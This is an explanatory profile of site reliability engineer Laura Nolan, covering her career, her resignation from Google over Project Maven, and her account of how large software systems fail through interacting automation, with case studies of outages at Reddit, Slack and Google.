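# Laura Nolan on how complex systems fail, and why it makes her doubt autonomous systems

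## Who is Laura Nolan, and what does a site reliability engineer do?

Laura Nolan is an Irish software engineer who keeps large computer systems running. She has done this work at Google, the workplace-messaging company Slack and a start-up called Stanza, and now does it at Reddit. In 2018 she resigned from Google over Project Maven, a US military programme to analyse drone surveillance footage with AI, and she has since campaigned for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. She has also written and lectured often about why big systems break in ways their builders did not expect. Her doubts about autonomous weapons draw on her experience with such systems.

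### The job

In site reliability engineering (SRE), engineers who also write software keep large software services running. The name comes from Google. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, Nolan dated the discipline to roughly 2003. She said the discipline had no definite founding date, so Google picked the day Ben Treynor joined the company.

A website that sells concert tickets might run on four identical machines, with a load balancer spreading incoming requests among them. Normally each machine is 60% busy, which leaves room for a small surge or the loss of one machine. Then a popular band puts its tour on sale, and all four climb to 90%. An engineer could start extra machines by hand, but most companies leave this to an autoscaler, a program that adds or removes machines according to measured load without a person making each decision. A common rule multiplies the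 number of machines by the measured load, divides by the target load and rounds up. With a target of 60%, that gives 4 × 90 / 60 = 6, so the autoscaler starts two more machines. At midnight the six machines are only 20% busy, the same rule gives 2, and the autoscaler shuts four of them down.

The autoscaler is part of the control plane, the software that manages other software, for example by adding machines or changing network settings. Nolan remembers working with much less of it. According to the slides for her 2024 talk *How we went from being astronauts to being mission control*, people used to configure servers by hand or nearly so and maintain the lists of machines behind each load balancer themselves, and there was no autoscaling because the owners had already bought enough capacity for the busiest hour. In the abstract of her 2023 talk *How to Make Your Automation a Better Team Player*,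 she called the move from changing systems directly to building control planes "a profound shift in the nature of our work".

Making the ticket site perfect would be expensive, and a customer on a patchy phone connection would not notice the difference. Engineers therefore set a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for how well the site should work, such as 99.9% of requests answered correctly over 30 days. If the site receives 30 million requests in that time, the target allows 30,000 failures, which is called the error budget. Suppose a faulty update makes half of all requests fail for one hour of average traffic. This would cause about 20,800 failures, or some 70% of the month's budget, and a team in that position will usually hold back risky changes for a while. For a service that is either wholly up or wholly down, the budget can be expressed as downtime, about 43 minutes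 a month at 99.9% and 22 minutes at 99.95%. Allspaw and Alexander (2026), in *Learning in SRE*, warn that engineers tend to focus on the missing 0.05% and seldom ask what makes the other 99.95% happen.

An incident is an unplanned event in which a service fails or works badly and people must respond. Incidents can spread. O'Reilly's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of the textbook that Google's engineers wrote about SRE, describes a service with five data centres. One stops serving traffic, then a second, then a third, and the remaining two overload because they cannot carry all the traffic. Even so, *Emergency Response*, another chapter of the same book, says, "Typically, no one is in physical danger". Most of Nolan's professional experience is with systems of this kind rather than with weapons, which do put people in physical danger.

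Nolan has little enthusiasm for the bureaucratic version of SRE, with its standard checklists and measurements. She told Screaming in the Cloud that when joining a new team, she would rather start a weekly production meeting than write SLOs, because people mostly know the big problems with their systems and need time to talk about them. Error rates and response times are also little help in telling whether the backups work. She focuses on the rare, enormous failure that takes a company down for days. She draws a comparison with the oil company BP, which she says received an award for avoiding everyday workplace injuries on the day of the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

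### The career

Nolan studied computer science at Trinity College Dublin and took a master's degree in advanced software engineering. She then worked on performance for an e-commerce business and in research and development at a large Irish software company before joining Google. Published accounts disagree about how long she stayed there. The introduction to her interview in Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) says nine years, while the host of Screaming in the Cloud said "over five". Documents from the time support the lower figure. USENIX's *Laura Nolan*, a speaker's biography from 2016, says she had been at Google since 2013, and a second USENIX biography, from 2017, says she had been there for four years. She left in June 2018, after about five years. At Google she worked on data pipelines, alerting and networking, and rose to staff site reliability engineer.

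She then took a sabbatical, and in the same year founded TechWontBuildIt Dublin, a group for technology workers with ethical concerns about their industry. By June 2019 she was at Slack, working mainly on load balancing and the network between services. By the end of 2022 she had moved to Stanza, where she and colleagues including Niall Murphy, who had also worked at Google, set out to build software that prioritizes incoming requests when a system is under strain. The candidates' statements for the USENIX (2026) board election list her as working at Reddit.

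USENIX, an association of computing researchers and practitioners, runs SREcon, the main conference for site reliability engineers. Nolan says she got involved with USENIX by accident around 2015. She co-chaired the European SREcon in 2017 and 2018, sits on the steering committee for all SREcon events, and has served on the USENIX board since 2020. The members re-elected her in 2026 for a term that began on 1 July.

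Nolan holds an MA in ethics from Dublin City University, and in 2024 she was completing a master's in human factors and systems safety at Lund University in Sweden. Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment. On the podcast she said the Lund course had shown her that software engineers had missed a body of research from the 1980s and 1990s on how operators in nuclear control rooms and aircraft cockpits make sense of their automation.

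### Project Maven

Nolan gave her fullest account of leaving Google to the Internet Health Report. In late 2017 she was the technical lead of a team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure. On a visit to San Francisco, another technical lead told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to be involved. The project was to build air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. When Nolan asked why the company would want anything so complex and expensive, she learned that it was for Project Maven.

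Nolan felt unable to discuss Maven with anyone outside Google, and colleagues told her it could not be happening. She took her objections to nearly every senior person she could reach. She also signed the open letter against Maven, which she credits to Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who organised much of the protest. Some employees supported the work, and executives presented it as help for American troops. Nolan suspected a commercial motive. Maven was a small contract, but Google was also bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract that she believed was worth $10 billion.

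Her main objection was to surveillance. As she describes the plans, the system would track everyone in an area in near real time, and a user could click on a house to see a timeline of its inhabitants' dealings with other people. Some of the areas were not active war zones. She pointed to *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people became afraid to send their children to school or attend funerals when drones were overhead.

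She also felt complicit. The New York Times' *Tech Workers Now Want to Know* (2018) described how engineers at large companies build infrastructure that almost every product relies on. One Google storage system, for instance, served Search, Maps and Gmail. Nolan told the newspaper that most Google engineers could hardly be sure their work did not contribute to such projects, and that if the organisation was doing something she found unacceptable, she was contributing to it.

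Nolan did not say that Maven would malfunction, and a Maven that worked perfectly would presumably have troubled her at least as much. Her engineering case against military autonomy came later.

In June 2018 Google said that it would not renew the Maven contract, but Nolan still resigned that month. Her final reason was the set of AI principles that executives had drawn up under pressure from staff. The principles ruled out AI weapons, but they ruled out surveillance projects only if these violated internationally accepted norms. Nolan thought no such norms existed beyond whatever the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wished to do. That overstates the gap somewhat, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, though it sets no detailed rule for drone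 footage. She also thought the promise about weapons missed the point, because a great deal of surveillance and analysis goes into each use of a weapon, "and that's the part Google's interested in". She expected to be able to speak more freely outside the company.

After Nolan spoke to The New York Times, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots invited her to talk at the United Nations, and she became a volunteer. She also joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which is a founding member of the campaign.

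The campaign uses "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that selects targets and applies force without a specific human decision to attack. Nolan's wording varies a little. In her 2019 essay *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, she described weapons that "can strike without a direct human decision to attack". A year later, in *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems*, she defined them as systems able to select targets and apply force "without meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the campaigners' standard that a person with enough time and context decides on each use of force. If software proposes a target and a soldier has a few seconds to approve it, the weapon falls outside the first definition, because a human has decided, but may well fall inside the second. Nolan treated such a system as a significant step towards an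 autonomous weapon, but not yet one. She does not equate autonomous weapons with AI, though she expects many of them to use it to identify targets.

### The writing

Most of Nolan's published work is for other engineers. Her chapter in Google's SRE textbook, "Managing Critical State", covers distributed consensus, the problem of getting several machines to agree on a fact, such as which of them is in charge, when some have failed or cannot reach the others. She contributed to two later collections, *Seeking SRE* and *97 Things Every SRE Should Know*. She also wrote a regular column for ;login:, the USENIX magazine. In an October 2021 piece for the magazine, "Gazing into the VOID", she argued that engineers get better at handling production problems by reading incident reports.

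She wrote such reports herself at Slack. The best known covers the company's outage of 4 January 2021. It inspired an engineer at Reddit to write longer, more narrative reports, according to The VOID podcast's *Laura Nolan and Control Pain*. Her conference talks include an introduction to load balancing in 2018 and the "mission control" talk in 2024. According to the abstract of the 2024 talk, problems in control planes have caused many major cloud outages.

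Nolan brought ethics into her professional writing early. On 14 June 2019, a year after leaving Google, she gave a talk called *Ethics in SRE* with Theo Schlossnagle of the monitoring company Circonus. Three weeks after the death of George Floyd, she sat down to write an article for the autumn 2020 issue of *;login:* about how distributed systems check the health of their machines. She wrote *SRE and Justice* instead, prompted by the Black Lives Matter movement.

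The textbook chapter, the Slack reports and the load-balancing talk contain no argument about AI or weapons. Even the 2024 slides mention the campaign only in the list of facts about the speaker. A reader who applies these pieces to a drone is making their own inference, though it may be a reasonable one.

Nolan draws the connection herself in a handful of places. In her 2019 campaign essay she opposes autonomous weapons "on technological grounds", starting from the fact that all software has bugs. In her 2020 essay she examines a US Army exercise and asks what thought its designers gave to the people operating the system. On Screaming in the Cloud in 2023 she said that, after many years of running computer systems, she found it outrageous to rely on a big distributed system and a shaky network to decide whom to target. The link is much looser in her slides for *Making your Automation a Better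 Team Player* (2023), which are about sharing mental work between people and computers. They quote Trae Stephens of the arms company Anduril on letting people and machines each do what they are good at, then Elon Musk's prediction that robots will do everything better than us.

The most recent case concerns AI tools rather than weapons. In *Responsible Use of ML in SRE Work* (October 2025), Nolan and Murphy asked which tasks engineers can reasonably delegate to machine-learning tools that may "hallucinate", and which they need to keep doing themselves.

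A third campaign essay, *No Dehumanising Tech*, makes a different argument against autonomous weapons, a moral one that would hold even if the software never failed. Nolan starts with welfare and immigration software and borrows the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's idea that bureaucracy distances officials from the effects of their orders. She sees automating the decision to kill as the logical end of that process.

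## Why can a large system fail when none of its parts is broken?

Two file servers can ruin the files they hold while both work as their builders intended. This example comes from Google's *Managing Critical State*, a textbook chapter by Nolan. A company keeps shared documents on pairs of servers, with one leader and one follower in each pair. If both wrote to the same files at once, they could corrupt the data beyond repair, so they exchange heartbeats, short regular messages that show the sender is still running. A server that stops receiving heartbeats sends its partner a command to shut down, then takes over the files.

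One day the network slows and heartbeats arrive late in both directions, so each server sends the other a shutdown command and takes over as leader. If the network loses both commands, the pair has two leaders, which engineers call split brain. If both commands arrive, both servers shut down and the pair has no leader.

### Agreement over an unreliable network

When a server stops hearing from its partner, the partner may have crashed, or the network may be slow, dropping some messages, or delaying traffic in one direction only. The waiting server receives nothing in any of these cases, so it cannot tell them apart. A longer wait makes false alarms rarer, but it also leaves the files without a leader for longer after a real crash. No wait is long enough to be certain of a crash, because an ordinary network has no upper limit on how late a message can be. The heartbeat method was standard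 in the industry, and Nolan calls it "conceptually unsound".

Her remedy is majority voting. In Paxos, the original method of this kind, a machine proposing a change first sends the others a number. Each recipient agrees only if it has not already received a higher one, and it records its agreement on disk so that a restart cannot erase it. Once a majority has agreed, the proposer can commit the change. Two rivals cannot both succeed, because any two majorities share at least one machine. Among five machines, for example, two separate groups of three would need six. In an example from Rutgers, a network fault splits five servers into a group of three and a group of two. The three can elect a leader and carry on, while the two must stop until the connection returns.

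To survive *f* failures, a group needs 2*f* + 1 machines. Three machines can survive one failure, and five can survive two, since the remaining three are still a majority of five. Four machines can survive only one failure, because a majority of four is also three. Nolan recommends five where an outage would be unacceptable. Most downtime comes from planned maintenance, and a group of five with one machine out for repairs can still survive an unexpected failure. These figures apply only if a faulty machine stops responding. If it might send wrong messages instead, the group needs 3*f* + 1 machines, or seven to survive two failures.

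Suppose each machine is down for one hour in 100, independently of the others. A group of five then lacks a majority for about one hour in 100,000. This improvement depends heavily on the failures being independent, and a power cut or a bad update can take out many machines together. Brooker (2021), discussing a database design at Amazon in *Quorum Availability*, notes that larger groups do better against a few unrelated failures but worse once more than half the machines are down. If each machine had a 60% chance of being down, a single machine would work 40% of the time, while a group of five would have a majority only 32% of the time.

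Computer scientists have proved that no method, including voting, can guarantee that a group will reach a decision over an unreliable network. Paxos guarantees only that the group will never reach two conflicting decisions. Nolan describes a database that passes the decision to a person in such cases, but she objects that these faults tend to come during larger emergencies, when the engineers are already overloaded. If the network is too damaged for the machines to elect a leader, she writes, a human is probably no better placed to choose one.

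### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers can define split brain exactly and have a proven method for dealing with it, but many other harmful interactions are ones nobody has thought to define. In her column *Constraints and Controls*, Nolan (2020) takes her main example from a talk by Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents. A fighter pilot on an exercise was to fire a dummy missile at another aircraft. One tube held the dummy and the others held live missiles. The pilot aimed, selected the dummy's tube and fired, and a live missile came out. The aircraft's selection system substituted another missile if something blocked the chosen tube, and an antenna was in front of the dummy. According to the slides for the talk, Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* (2019), nobody involved knew that the software could do this.

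A large system can fail when its parts interact in an unforeseen way, even if each part works as designed. Such a failure is called a systems accident. Nolan's example from her own field is an outage at Reddit on 11 August 2016. Reddit's engineers were moving ZooKeeper, a service that uses majority voting to keep shared records consistent. The site's autoscaler used those records to determine which servers were healthy, so the engineers turned it off first. A program that manages the settings on Reddit's machines detected this manual change and reversed it, turning the autoscaler back on.

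According to Reddit's account, quoted in a Brigham Young University summary (BYU-SE, *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*), the autoscaler then read the half-moved records and shut down many of the site's servers in 16 seconds. Reddit was down for an hour and a half, then slow for about another hour and a half while its caches, which store recently used data, refilled. The Register (2016) reported that the engineers had switched off ZooKeeper itself, but Reddit's account supports Nolan's version.

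Whether an autoscaler that destroys healthy servers based on half a database is broken depends partly on what we mean by "broken". Leveson's slides describe a similar case on the Boeing 787, where one unit was supposed to blow battery smoke out of the aircraft and another was supposed to shut down electronics when the battery ran low. The second unit cut the power to the ventilation, so the smoke stayed in. The software met all its requirements, but they were unsafe. An engineer can call that a defect, but testing each unit against its own requirements would not have found it.

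Traditional risk analysis has the same gap. An analyst divides a system into parts, estimates how often each will fail, and combines the estimates. If ZooKeeper, the autoscaler and the settings program each broke down on one day in 1,000, the analyst would expect trouble on about three days in 1,000. But on 11 August none of the three had broken down, so the estimate does not cover what happened, and making each program ten times more reliable would not have helped.

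Leveson lists the assumptions behind this arithmetic: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as together, there are no feedback loops, and it is enough to examine interactions two at a time. Reddit's engineers had foreseen the danger of combining an autoscaler with a half-moved ZooKeeper and had taken a precaution, but a third program undid it. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs to check and 161,700 groups of three. In *What SRE Could Be*, her slides for a 2022 talk, Nolan adds that complex systems change constantly and that their history affects their behaviour, so even a complete check would soon be out of date.

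Failure rates are still the right tool for deciding whether to run three replicas or five, provided the failures are independent.

### Constraints, controls and feedback

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as failures to keep a whole system within its safety limits. The analysis starts from a hazard, a condition that could lead to a loss. For a public water supply, the hazard is people drinking contaminated water. The analyst then derives constraints from the hazard. The water must meet certain standards, and if it falls below them, someone must reduce the danger, perhaps by telling people to boil it. Controls enforce these constraints, and feedback shows whether the controls are working. After an accident, investigators look for the control that was missing or inadequate.

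Nolan illustrates control and feedback with an autoscaler. It manages three machines and has three settings: never run fewer than three machines, add more when the processors are over 60% busy, and wait 120 seconds between changes. These settings are the *reference channel*, which carries instructions in, and the measurements of load are the *measuring channel*, which carries information out.

If the load rises until the three machines are each 80% busy, the autoscaler starts a fourth, and spreading the work over four machines brings each down to 60%. The autoscaler pauses after adding a machine because the new one takes time to start. Without the pause, it would keep measuring 80% and start a fifth and a sixth machine unnecessarily.

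A controller also needs a *process model*, its picture of the system's state. Leveson's slides name an incorrect process model as a common cause of accidents involving software or people. Nolan does not apply these terms to Reddit, but they fit it well. The autoscaler's process model was the list of servers in ZooKeeper, which was incomplete. The missing constraint was that the autoscaler must stay off until the move was finished. Only a manual setting enforced it, and another controller's job was to reverse manual settings.

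People are part of the control system too. For a nuclear reactor, Nolan notes, the system can extend to the government and the courts. In her field it includes the engineers who run a service and their managers. She compares the reference channel to an SLO, the numerical target for a service, and the measuring channel to the measurements that engineers check against it. Her team-level examples include the weekly production meeting and the error budget. Feedback takes longer to reach managers, which weakens their control, so they should watch patterns over several quarters rather than try to steer day to day.

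Leveson reports a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, that compared a hazard analysis based on STAMP with traditional techniques on the design of a safety system for a nuclear plant. Teams of experts applied the traditional techniques, while two students spent two weeks on the STAMP analysis. The organisers revealed only afterwards that a plant with that design had already had a serious incident. Only the students' analysis had found the scenario. The result is impressive, but the students were from Leveson's side and the report of the trial is her own.

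### Small failures and large ones

On The VOID podcast, Nolan called major outages "a different category of beast" from minor ones. In an everyday incident, a team uses up a little of its error budget, finds the fault and fixes it. The outages that last for hours and reach the front page often involve powerful automation going wrong. She rejects the idea of a single pyramid with many small incidents at the bottom and a few disasters at the top. Because the two kinds have different causes, she argues, reducing the number of small incidents does not reduce the risk of large ones, and counting the small ones does not measure that risk.

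Nolan uses Deepwater Horizon, the BP drilling disaster of April 2010 that killed 11 workers, to make a point about measurement. BP's award was based on a low count of everyday injuries, which may well have been accurate but did not measure the pressure in the well. She told Screaming in the Cloud she worried that site reliability engineers were "doing SRE a little bit like BP".

For a website with a 99.9% availability target, one three-day outage uses up 100 months of permitted downtime. Meeting the target for three years would not rule out such an outage. If three-day outages happened at random, once a year on average, about one company in 20 would still get through three years without any. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), a post by another reliability engineer, likewise advises looking continually for problems in the system, however good last quarter's availability was.

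Nolan calls the large events black swans, which she defines as outliers that are hard to predict and severe in impact. She sorts them into six categories in the slides for her talk *What breaks our systems* (2019).

| Category | One of her examples | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting limits | Instapaper's database reached a 2-terabyte limit that nobody knew about. The service was down for over a day. | Test with more data than the system now holds, and set alerts for known limits |
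| Spreading slowness | Trouble at Amazon's cloud took down HostedGraphite, which did not run there. Slow connections from customers who did had filled its load balancers. | Put a deadline on every request and limit retries |
| Thundering herds | GitHub came back after an outage, and the rush of waiting work overwhelmed CircleCI's database. | Decide in advance which requests to drop or postpone |
| Automation interactions | A Google engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure and sent the company's entire content delivery network. | Limit how much automation can do at once, and make it easy to turn off |
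| Cyberattacks | Malware entered Maersk through an office computer, and the shipping company turned off its global network. | Divide systems into zones and control traffic between them |
| Dependency loops | GitHub's main applications would not start after a power failure because they needed a cache that was itself unhealthy. | Build in layers, and practise starting everything from nothing |

Nolan argues that unpredictable events are worth classifying because, although each one is unique, the patterns recur and engineers can defend against them. For example, engineers can't predict which updates will be faulty, but they catch most of the bad ones by trying every update on a few machines first. She says her list is not exhaustive, and it has changed over time. Her abstract for an earlier version of the talk, also called *What Breaks Our Systems* (Nolan, 2018), included "queries of death"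 (single requests that crash whatever handles them) and deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever.

Safety researchers disagree about the pyramid, however. It goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that every major injury comes with 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, discussed a study of American mines in an interview with the trade magazine ISHN. He and his colleagues found that less severe events at a mine helped to predict a later death there. This is evidence against the strongest form of Nolan's claim, that small incidents are no guide to the risk of large ones.

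The Safety Mag, however, reports a study by the safety consultancy BST, which concluded that serious injuries have different causes from minor ones. The causes of serious injuries included missing controls, lax procedures and badly designed equipment. Two bruises may look identical in a company's records even if one came from a hallway collision and the other from an incident that could have killed someone. BST recommends looking for high-risk situations, which it calls precursors, instead of counting injuries.

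The two findings are compatible. A badly run mine may have more of every kind of accident, in which case its minor injuries would help to predict a death even if preventing them saved nobody. Both studies concern physical injuries, which are only loosely comparable to errors on a website. Nolan goes too far, at least as a rule for every industry, when she says that one "cannot estimate" the risk of big incidents from small ones, because a poor record on small faults may well be a warning. The mining study is still consistent with her more modest point that a good record is weak evidence of safety.

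### General and local knowledge

If the count of small incidents is a poor guide, engineers need another way to tell where a system is dangerous. In *Seeing Like an SRE*, Nolan (2021) describes trying to write a general list of things to monitor in any software system. The list was sound, but it would not have been enough for a new engineer to set up good monitoring, because the engineer would not know the system.

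Nolan explains the problem using two terms from *Seeing Like a State* by James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist. *Techne* is universal knowledge that people can write down, such as the boiling point of water or the rule that every request between programs should have a deadline. *Metis* is local, practical knowledge that comes from experience. Scott's example is the harbour pilot, who knows the tides, currents and shifting sandbars of one port and could not do the same job in another. When Nolan joined a team that ran network equipment at Google, she knew the protocols but still had to learn how to restore a router's previous configuration, and her new colleagues laughed at her for not recognising a standard plug-in component.

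Scott's larger subject is how states simplify what they govern in order to understand it, for instance by introducing surnames or laying out cities on a grid. Nolan thinks software companies do something similar with standard tools and targets, and she approves up to a point. She compares standardisation to dredging a shipping channel and marking the obstructions, which makes the pilot's job easier but doesn't replace the pilot. She has seen the limits of standardisation in the reviews that companies hold before a new service goes live. A review by the team that will run the service typically takes three months or more and finds plenty to fix, while a central team with a checklist usually finds little. A friend with 25 years' experience once passed a system by checklist, then tried to use it and found it was "a giant Potemkin village".

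Foreseeing a systems accident tends to require metis, the practical knowledge that comes from working with a particular system. At Reddit in August 2016, someone would have had to know that the settings program would reverse a manual change and that the autoscaler would then read a half-moved database. No textbook could have contained those facts.

Nolan concludes that metis is the one part of the job "that we are unlikely to ever automate away". Her examples show that a checklist cannot replace local knowledge, and that standard tools reduce the need for it only somewhat. They do not show that software could never acquire such knowledge as a pilot does, from long exposure to one port. Her essay, written in April 2021, is about checklists and infrastructure and does not discuss AI.

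Metis is slow to acquire, particularly where serious incidents are rare, so Nolan suggests drawing on other people's. She published *Gazing into the VOID* the day after Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went down for more than six hours in October 2021. Phones and web pages around the world kept retrying Facebook's address, and traffic to the servers that look up internet addresses rose by as much as 30 times. Some of those servers could not handle the load. Facebook had plenty of engineers and spare machines, but Nolan (2021) argues that scale can make matters worse because the complexity and automation that come with it create new ways to fail.

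Nolan writes that she learned much of what she knows about reliability by attending incident reviews and reading internal reports at Google. Engineers at small companies see fewer incidents, so she welcomed the launch of the Verica Open Incident Database (the VOID), a searchable collection of public reports. Verica later said it had examined nearly 10,000 incidents. Nolan wants engineers to read the reports. *Ditch the Template*, her slides for a 2022 talk on writing incident reports, recommends concentrating on narrative rather than metadata. A narrative can record that someone turned the autoscaler off and something else turned it on again, which a table of durations would leave out.

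Nolan says that public incident reports may be biased or incomplete. She suspects that reading them prevents outages, but "we cannot count the incidents that do not occur". She is more confident that reading them helps engineers respond to outages. Incidents very rarely repeat exactly, but an engineer who recognises a cascading failure, and has read how several other teams stopped one, has some idea of what to try.

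## What goes wrong when software runs the system, and would AI do better?

Nolan (2019) asked in *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity* why a single server can have better uptime than Google's cloud. Engineers who manage a small system by hand rarely change it, and when it breaks after a change, somebody usually knows what they just did and can undo it. With thousands of machines, hardware fails all the time and there is too much work to do by hand, so companies automate it with control planes. In the usual design, one program in each data centre collects measurements, a central program chooses settings for the whole system, and local programs apply them.

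Nolan accepts that this design saves money and copes well with routine hardware faults, but she objects that it distances engineers from their systems. She takes a comparison from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. When the Apollo 13 accident happened, the astronauts knew they had just started an operation on a gas tank, and they felt a jolt and saw liquid oxygen venting. Mission control had detailed measurements but was confused about what had happened. Nolan writes that systems administrators used to be like the astronauts and are becoming like mission control.

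### Outages in the control plane

Amazon's engineers were in mission control's position on Christmas Eve 2012, after the control plane lost some of its data about load balancers. Customers could create and manage new load balancers, but their requests to manage existing ones failed. The existing ones kept working until they grew or shrank or someone tried to change their settings. According to the slides for Nolan's "mission control" talk, the engineers took more than four hours to notice this pattern and about 24 hours to recover fully.

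Her column examines two Google outages in which several control planes affected one another. On 11 April 2016 Google removed an unused block of internet addresses from its network settings. A timing bug in the program that distributes those settings then deleted every address block belonging to Google Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines. Another program tried the new settings at one site and detected a problem, but the distributing program mishandled the warning and kept sending the settings to one site after another. Outside checks kept succeeding because traffic went to the remaining sites. When the last site dropped out, Compute Engine lost its outside connections for 18 minutes.

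On 2 June 2019, automated maintenance at one Google location turned off the network's control plane across the whole region because of two wrong settings and a bug. The network ran on its last instructions for several minutes and then withdrew capacity. The disruption lasted up to 4 hours and 25 minutes. Engineers found the cause fairly quickly, but they had to rebuild data the control plane had lost.

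Nolan concludes that engineers probably cannot work out every way several healthy control planes might interact, and certainly cannot once some of them have bugs. She suspects these systems may never be as reliable as the single server.

That comparison is a little unfair, since one server could never do the cloud's work. Google's SRE textbook makes the case for automation with an advertising database. Switching to a standby copy by hand took 30 to 90 minutes, which limited the database to 99% availability at best. An automatic program did 95% of the switches in under 30 seconds, so two switches a week would cause about a minute of downtime, or 0.01% of the time. However, the switches had become so frequent largely because Google was putting the database under the control of another automated system, which moved programs between machines once or twice a week. The switching program was therefore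 largely solving a problem that the other system had created. Google still had a good reason for the change, which freed about 60% of the hardware.

### Slack, 4 January 2021

In Slack's outage of 4 January 2021, two automatic rules worked against each other. The times and figures come from Nolan's report for Slack (2021). 4 January was the first working Monday of the year, when Slack goes overnight from its quietest period to one of its busiest days. Users' apps also download more than usual after a break. Slack could add servers to meet the demand, but Amazon managed the hubs that linked Slack's networks, and one hub did not grow fast enough and began dropping data.

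At 6:57 a.m. Pacific time, 99% of messages were still getting through, compared with more than 99.999% normally. The engineers had already lost their dashboards, which depended on the same hub. Slack went down at 7:00, during one of the small traffic peaks that occur every half hour when reminders and other automatic messages go out.

Slack adjusted its number of web servers based on how busy the processors were and how many of the available worker threads were in use. A worker thread handles one request at a time. It stays occupied while it waits for a reply from a database, but waiting uses almost no processing power.

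Suppose a server has 50 threads and 10 processor cores, and each request needs 20 milliseconds of processing and 80 of waiting. At 300 requests a second, 30 threads and 6 cores are in use, which is 60% of each. Then the network slows and the wait grows to 480 milliseconds. Each request now takes half a second, so the server can finish only 100 requests a second, with all its threads busy and only 2 cores in use. If both rules have a target of 60%, as on the ticket site, the processor rule would remove two-thirds of the servers and the thread rule would increase their number by two-thirds.

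At Slack the processor rule acted first and removed a moderate number of servers. This abruptly disconnected some engineers who had logged in to those servers to investigate, and the team turned off the removals. The thread rule tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15. A program called provision-service had to set up each one over the same slow network, and it hit a limit on open files and an Amazon quota. Most of the new servers never became usable but still counted towards Slack's maximum, so engineers had to clear them out.

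The engineers had provision-service working again by about 8:15, and by 9:15 Slack was slow but usable. Amazon's own monitoring had alerted its staff, who increased the hub's capacity by hand. The network was back to normal by 10:40.

On The VOID podcast, Nolan said that no human who knew about the incident would have shrunk the main web service. She also cited a textbook's advice never to put two automatic controllers on the same thing. The automation clearly made this outage worse, but some of it helped. Slack's load balancers have a "panic mode" that spreads requests across all servers when many of them fail their health checks, and Slack partly credits it for the recovery. Panic mode works because mass failures of this kind often come from a bad network rather than hundreds of broken servers, a possibility the scaling rules didn't account for.

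### Forgotten programs and empty lists

Slack had already had a slower control-plane failure on 12 May 2020. Slack's *Tuesday May 12, 2020* (2020) says customers could not connect for 48 minutes. Nolan's longer report for Slack (2020) traces the failure to that morning, when a database problem led the autoscaler to add 75% more web servers, bringing the total to slightly more than the load balancers had slots for. A small program kept the slots up to date, but it looked for empty slots for new servers before freeing the slots of servers that had gone. With no slots empty, it kept failing for eight hours. In the late afternoon the autoscaler began removing the oldest servers first, and those were the only working servers on most load balancers' lists. An alert for this situation was broken. Nolan told the podcast that one person had written the program and nobody had updated it since.

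Google once wiped its content delivery network, the machines that keep copies of data close to users, within minutes. Google's *Postmortem Culture* explains that engineers repeated a removal procedure for one rack after its machines were already gone. The list of machines to erase was therefore empty, which the software treated as no restriction. Reinstalling everything took two days. Nolan counts this among the big control-plane outages, but very few users noticed, because Google's main data centres had enough spare capacity to serve them.

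*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes how Google limits such damage. Before doing anything disruptive, a program must get permission from a central service. The service might deny a request, for example, if 5% of the content delivery machines in a data centre are already restarting. When Google had a similar accident three years after the wipe, its earlier fixes kept the damage much smaller. In her talk, Nolan recommends such guardrails, which work even when nobody has predicted the sequence of failures.

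### Prostheses and amplifiers

Nolan's explanation of these outages goes back to research on industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can add to its human operators' problems instead of solving them. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but the designers' own mistakes become a major source of trouble. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Their skills also fade without practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on their years of running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Nolan adds that operators now have to understand the automation as well as the system underneath it.

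Researchers who study joint cognitive systems treat people and machines as one unit that shares the work of understanding and deciding. For Nolan, such a system includes autoscalers, monitoring and even the written instructions for engineers on call. In her 2023 slides on making automation a "team player", she contrasts two types of tool, prostheses and amplifiers. A prosthesis does something for people and hides how the system works. Her example is a ready-made program that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave its teams for sending messages between services. It helped teams get started quickly, but it hid so much that a small change in settings could send a large share of the messages down one channel and delay them. An amplifier helps people understand the system accurately. It summarises, but it also lets them inspect every detail and makes the system's limits clear.

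Nolan therefore proposes rules for anyone building automation. The software should show the steps it is about to take, in order, along with the resources it needs and those available. It should explain what it has done and why, somewhere easy to find. A person under pressure should be able to stop or override it at once, without clicking through five screens. She criticises Terraform, a popular tool for setting up infrastructure, because its "plan" shows the present state and the end state but not the order of the steps. Operators have to work out for themselves whether it will delete the old machine before creating the new one.

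These rules would have helped on 4 January 2021, though they would not have repaired the network. A display of planned actions could have shown that 1,200 new servers would exceed the quota, and a single switch could have stopped the removals sooner. Slack's engineers sometimes turned autoscaling off during later incidents. Nolan concedes that good tools are expensive and that it is unrealistic to expect a company with a hundred engineers to build its own.

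### AI tools during an incident

One of the 2023 slides describes a hypothetical assistant that offers to roll back the latest release. Nolan warns that people who receive a specific recommendation tend to think of fewer alternatives, which is dangerous when nobody yet knows the cause. She would rather a tool list past causes of a problem and how to check for each. Her warning also applies to written instructions. The abstract for Nolan and Murphy's 2025 session raises the broader question of where engineers could, without creating unacceptable risks, ease the burden on the people who run software.

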